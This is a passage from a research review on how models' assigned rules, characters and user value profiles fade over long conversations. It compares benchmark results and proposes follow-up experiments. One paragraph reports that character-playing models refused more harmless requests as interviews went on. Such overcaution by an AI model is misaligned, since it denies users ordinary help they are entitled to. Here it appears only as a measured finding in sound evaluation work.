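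The 63-point fall overstates the fading, because a reply at turn 50 had to obey three rules and a reply at turn 1 only one. The judge's errors also lower the score more when a reply must obey more rules. The judge failed 11.7% of replies written to obey one rule. At that rate, a model that never broke a rule would score 88% with one rule and 69% with three, if the errors were independent.

The number of rules alone can't explain the results, though. After the third rule was added, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with three, even though two of the rules were more recent. *SEQUOR* suggests that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with new ones. They may also treat a new rule as a replacement for the old one, or copy the pattern of their own earlier replies, which didn't follow the new rule. Knowing which rule each failed reply broke would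 help distinguish these explanations, because copying would mostly break the newest rule, while the other problems would cause more failures on the older ones.

In two of the schedules, a new rule replaced the old one every 5 or 10 turns. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each change, even at turn 41. This is evidence against total conversation length as the main cause of the decline.

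In *SEQUOR*, accuracy often fell faster after a rule was replaced than it had after the first turn. By then the conversation contained many replies that followed earlier rules, and the model may have drifted back toward them. A user who restates their values at turn 40 might get good advice at once, but for fewer turns than the first time. *SEQUOR* never restated the same rule, so it doesn't test this directly.

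Some of the decline may simply be due to lost text. When a conversation grew longer than a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, the software cut the oldest part, which could have included a rule given only at turn 1. This can't explain the average fall of 27 points when rules were added and replaced at random, because every rule in force had appeared within the last 15 turns. However, more rules may have applied to later replies in those conversations.

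### Characters fade faster during tasks

Luz de Araujo and colleagues varied the kind of conversation as well as its length. The seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Some dialogues were interviews, with questions such as "What are your core values, and how do they guide your decisions?" Others used requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe and one about a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model went through every dialogue twice, with the messages in a different order each time, for a total of 36 dialogues per model, including the unsteered ones.

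The researchers used a branch probe on a large scale. They cut each finished dialogue at ten points, from no history to the whole dialogue, and asked the test questions after each of these histories. Running a new dialogue of more than 100 rounds for every test question would have been too expensive.

Fidelity to the character declined in both kinds of dialogue, but more during tasks. The models' answers to questions about personality also moved toward those of the unsteered baseline, particularly after tasks. These questions were the same after both kinds of dialogue, so that difference was not due to different questions. During the dialogues themselves, scores could be lower throughout the tasks because a recipe gives a model less room to show a character than a question about childhood does.

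The difference between interviews and tasks remained when the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. The longest dialogue for each model had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and fit within that model's context window, so the character description always remained in context.

The researchers also used software to find groups of words that distinguished the characters' answers from unsteered ones. It found 41% fewer after the full dialogue than with no history. Larger models lost less of their character, but the decline was significant even in the largest.

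Some measures moved toward the baseline, but refusals of harmless requests moved away from it during interviews. Models playing a character refused more of these requests than unsteered models at the start, and in interviews they refused even more as the dialogue went on. A tester who assumed that all drift leads back to the default would miss this change.

An interview can reinforce the model's character in two ways. The user addresses the character directly and asks about its past, work and values, and the model's answers stay in the conversation as examples of how the character talks. In a task dialogue, the user might ask for a recipe and get a reply that is mostly ingredients, so neither side adds much about the character.

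A researcher could test the two reminders separately by adding only one of them to a task dialogue. In one version, the user might write "Lestat, could I have a recipe for shortbread?" while the model's earlier replies stayed plain. In another, the request would be plain, but the earlier replies would be rewritten in Lestat's voice. If the model kept the character better in the second version, its own replies would be the more important reminder.

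One result doesn't fit this explanation well. On questions about the character's background or expertise, the models declined about equally after interviews and after tasks. Such questions remind the model of its character, so the preceding dialogue may matter less. The judge was only moderately reliable on this measure, which could also have hidden a difference.

A conversation in which the user keeps mentioning their parents resembles the interview behind their value profile, so it repeatedly reminds the model of their values. If the same person spends nine turns on removal firms and tax forms and then asks whether to take the job, the model has had few reminders. A test made up only of questions about family would probably overestimate how well the steering lasts for this user.

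### Which lengths matter in use

The dialogues in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers intended the shorter histories to cover normal use. But the ten histories are evenly spaced, so the first two after the empty one are about 11 and 22 rounds long, and these tests give little information about the first ten rounds. The fidelity scores for the dialogue replies themselves provide some of the missing information.

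WildChat is an imperfect guide to the conversation lengths that matter now. Its conversations date from 2024 or earlier, and people have since begun using models for much longer work, such as the coding session of 9,643 turns that Ding and colleagues tested. Long conversations also make up a larger share of replies than of conversations, since one conversation of 100 turns contains as many replies as 50 conversations of two turns. People who want a model to follow their values through a difficult decision may also have longer conversations than most.

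A developer can weight the results by the lengths of their own users' conversations. Here is an invented example.

| Part of the conversation | Share of all replies | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–5 | 70% | 0.90 |
| Turns 6–20 | 25% | 0.80 |
| After turn 20 | 5% | 0.50 |

Adherence averages 0.86 over all replies but is only 0.50 at turn 30, when users have told the model the most about their situation. It is better to report adherence at several conversation lengths than to choose one as typical.

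### Studies that find little or no decline

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations of four to ten user turns. Each of the 1,245 tasks in the length analysis had one to three format rules, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. The first rule always came in the opening message. Another model had written the earlier replies, and a program checked whether the final reply obeyed every rule.

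Longer conversations didn't lower the pass rate, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The average pass rate did fall as rules were added, from 33.4% of tasks with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual rules that models obeyed didn't fall, so extra rules mainly gave them more chances to miss one.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) has mixed results on conversation length. Eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots and recorded their feelings and their opinions of the replies. Eleven models then read the conversations and tried to predict these records. The models did about equally well on conversations with up to six turns and on longer ones. Within conversations, however, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last.

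These two results are compatible. Short and long conversations differ in their speakers and topics, which can hide a small effect. Comparing early and late turns of the same conversation removes those differences. But the late turns may have been harder to interpret, and the decline wasn't significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small, older models 999 factual questions, either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural, related to the question, vague or misleading, and the models could answer "I don't know". Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose with length. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often as misleading conversations grew longer. But longer misleading conversations contain more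 misleading messages, so the added pressure, rather than length itself, could explain the decline.

A fourth study, *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested voice models that guide a user through a procedure, such as an insurance claim, and have to resume it after an interruption. A judge compared each reply with one from GPT-4o Audio. The win rate fell as conversations got longer for 24 of 26 model configurations. At the average rates of decline, a closed model that started level with GPT-4o Audio would win 44% of comparisons after 15 more user messages, and an open-weight model would win 31%.

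The win rates of GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5 didn't fall. However, a falling win rate shows only that a model got worse relative to GPT-4o Audio, which may also change as conversations get longer. All the estimates come from the same 45 conversations, whose later steps may be harder.

| Study | User turns | What the model had to do | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEQUOR* | 1–50 | Follow form and style rules | Clear decline |
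| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 0 to over 100 before the test | Play a character | Clear decline |
| Xu and colleagues | 4–10 | Follow format rules | None detected |
| Lubrano and colleagues | 5 or more | Predict people's feelings and opinions | Mixed |
| Neergaard and colleagues | 1–21 | Answer factual questions | Mostly none or positive |
| Salimi and colleagues | Up to about 20 | Resume a procedure | Decline relative to another model |

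### Range, task or statistical power

Xu and colleagues point out that much longer conversations may behave differently, and cite *SEQUOR* as an example. But the range of conversation lengths can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in *SEQUOR* fell within five or ten turns of a new rule. In *DIAL*, more than half of the effect of a concept named once was gone by the second turn, and a study that starts at four turns would miss such an early drop.

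The differences between the tasks probably matter more. Neither Neergaard and colleagues nor Lubrano and colleagues gave the models a value profile or character to maintain. They tested whether length makes models less accurate in general, but a model's steering could fade without any loss of accuracy.

The format rules in Xu and colleagues' study are a form of steering, but many were difficult from the start, and models followed only 37.5% of them on average. A model that can't write 26 sentences beginning with the letters A to Z in order will fail at turn 4 and at turn 10 for the same reason. The benchmark's instructions about tone and persona are closer to a value profile, and models followed them about 90% of the time, but the analysis of length covered only the format rules.

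The borrowed replies in Xu and colleagues' conversations may also have hidden a decline. In the printed example, the earlier replies obey the rules, so they show the tested model what to do. Salimi and colleagues also used prepared histories and still found a relative decline, so borrowed replies don't always hide one. Rerunning Xu and colleagues' conversations with each model writing its own replies would show how much the borrowed ones affected the results.

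The way the researchers chose their tasks could have had a similar effect. They kept a task only if a strong model obeyed every rule in at least one of eight attempts at the final reply. If long conversations make rules harder to follow, this filter would remove more of the difficult long tasks than the difficult short ones, and the remaining tasks would show a smaller effect of conversation length than the original set.

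The conversations also differed in how often the subject changed. Those in Xu and colleagues' study developed a single task, such as a poem that the user kept asking the model to revise. Of the two studies with a clear decline, one used questions about a series of daily activities and the other used unrelated requests for recipes and travel plans. Changes of subject might therefore explain part of the apparent effect of length, though Leins and colleagues found a large decline in conversations entirely about school.

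Xu and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose by 0.53 percentage points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, so a fall of more than about two points between four and ten turns is unlikely. But the average pass rate was only 26%, so even if the effect faded enough to matter to users, the rate might fall very little. This makes the test's statistical power hard to judge.

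In the one-rule conversations in *SEQUOR*, average accuracy fell by 26 points over 49 turns. It must have started at 63% or higher, because it fell by 63 points in the conversations where rules were added. The average loss per turn was therefore at most about 0.8% of the initial accuracy. The same proportional loss from a pass rate of 26% would be about 0.2 points per turn, which Xu and colleagues' interval doesn't rule out. Their result is good evidence against a steep fall between four and ten turns, but weak evidence against a slow one.

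None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Larger models lost less of their character in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, and the best model in *SEQUOR* declined less than half as much as the average when given one rule. Newer models may therefore hold their steering for longer, but measuring the improvement will require new tests.

### Which subjects move a model

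Conversation topic had a modest effect in Lubrano and colleagues' study, explaining at most 2.2% of the variation in any score. Models did worst on conversations about romantic relationships. But the models were only reading the conversations, and topic may have more influence on a model that is taking part.

*The Assistant Axis* provides more direct evidence on how far unsteered models move from their default character. Three simulated users each talked to three models for up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. Each user had 100 conversations with each model on each topic.

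The models stayed close to their default in the coding and writing conversations but moved much further from it when the user worked through emotional problems or asked whether AI systems are self-aware. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, so it doesn't depend on one simulator's writing style.

The researchers also grouped the user's messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the largest departures.

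| Messages that kept the model near its default | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a specific, limited task | Pressure to reflect on how the model works |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular writer's voice |
| Practical instructions | Disclosure of emotional vulnerability |

These results show models moving away from their default, while a model whose steering fades usually moves toward it, which may explain why the two studies are consistent. If practical requests keep an unsteered model near its default, they could also draw a model with an assigned character back to its default, as happened in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' task dialogues. This is an inference, because *The Assistant Axis* didn't measure these conversations with steered models.

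A model can also move away from its default without moving toward the user's values. If the user with the family shop writes about being afraid for their father, the model may become less like its usual assistant and still tell the user to put themselves first. A tester would have to score the advice as well as the distance from the default.

Subject and length are also hard to separate in these conversations. The user's latest message predicted well how close the next reply would be to the default, but it explained only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. One likely reason is that consecutive messages tend to be alike, so most small changes between replies have other causes. The gradual movement in the emotional conversations could therefore come from the user's messages slowly becoming more personal rather than from the number of turns.

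A researcher could test whether the earlier conversation contributed to a shift away from the default at turn 12 by sending the user's message from that turn, with any facts it depends on, at the start of a new conversation. If the reply is just as far from the default, the message is enough to explain the shift. If the reply is closer to the default, the earlier conversation contributed.

The same test would work for a value profile. In half of the conversations, the user with the family shop might ask for a moving checklist at turn 2 and write about their father's illness at turn 10. The other half would reverse the order. Comparing the two checklists would show how position affects the response to a practical request, and comparing the two replies about the father would show how it affects the response to an emotional one.
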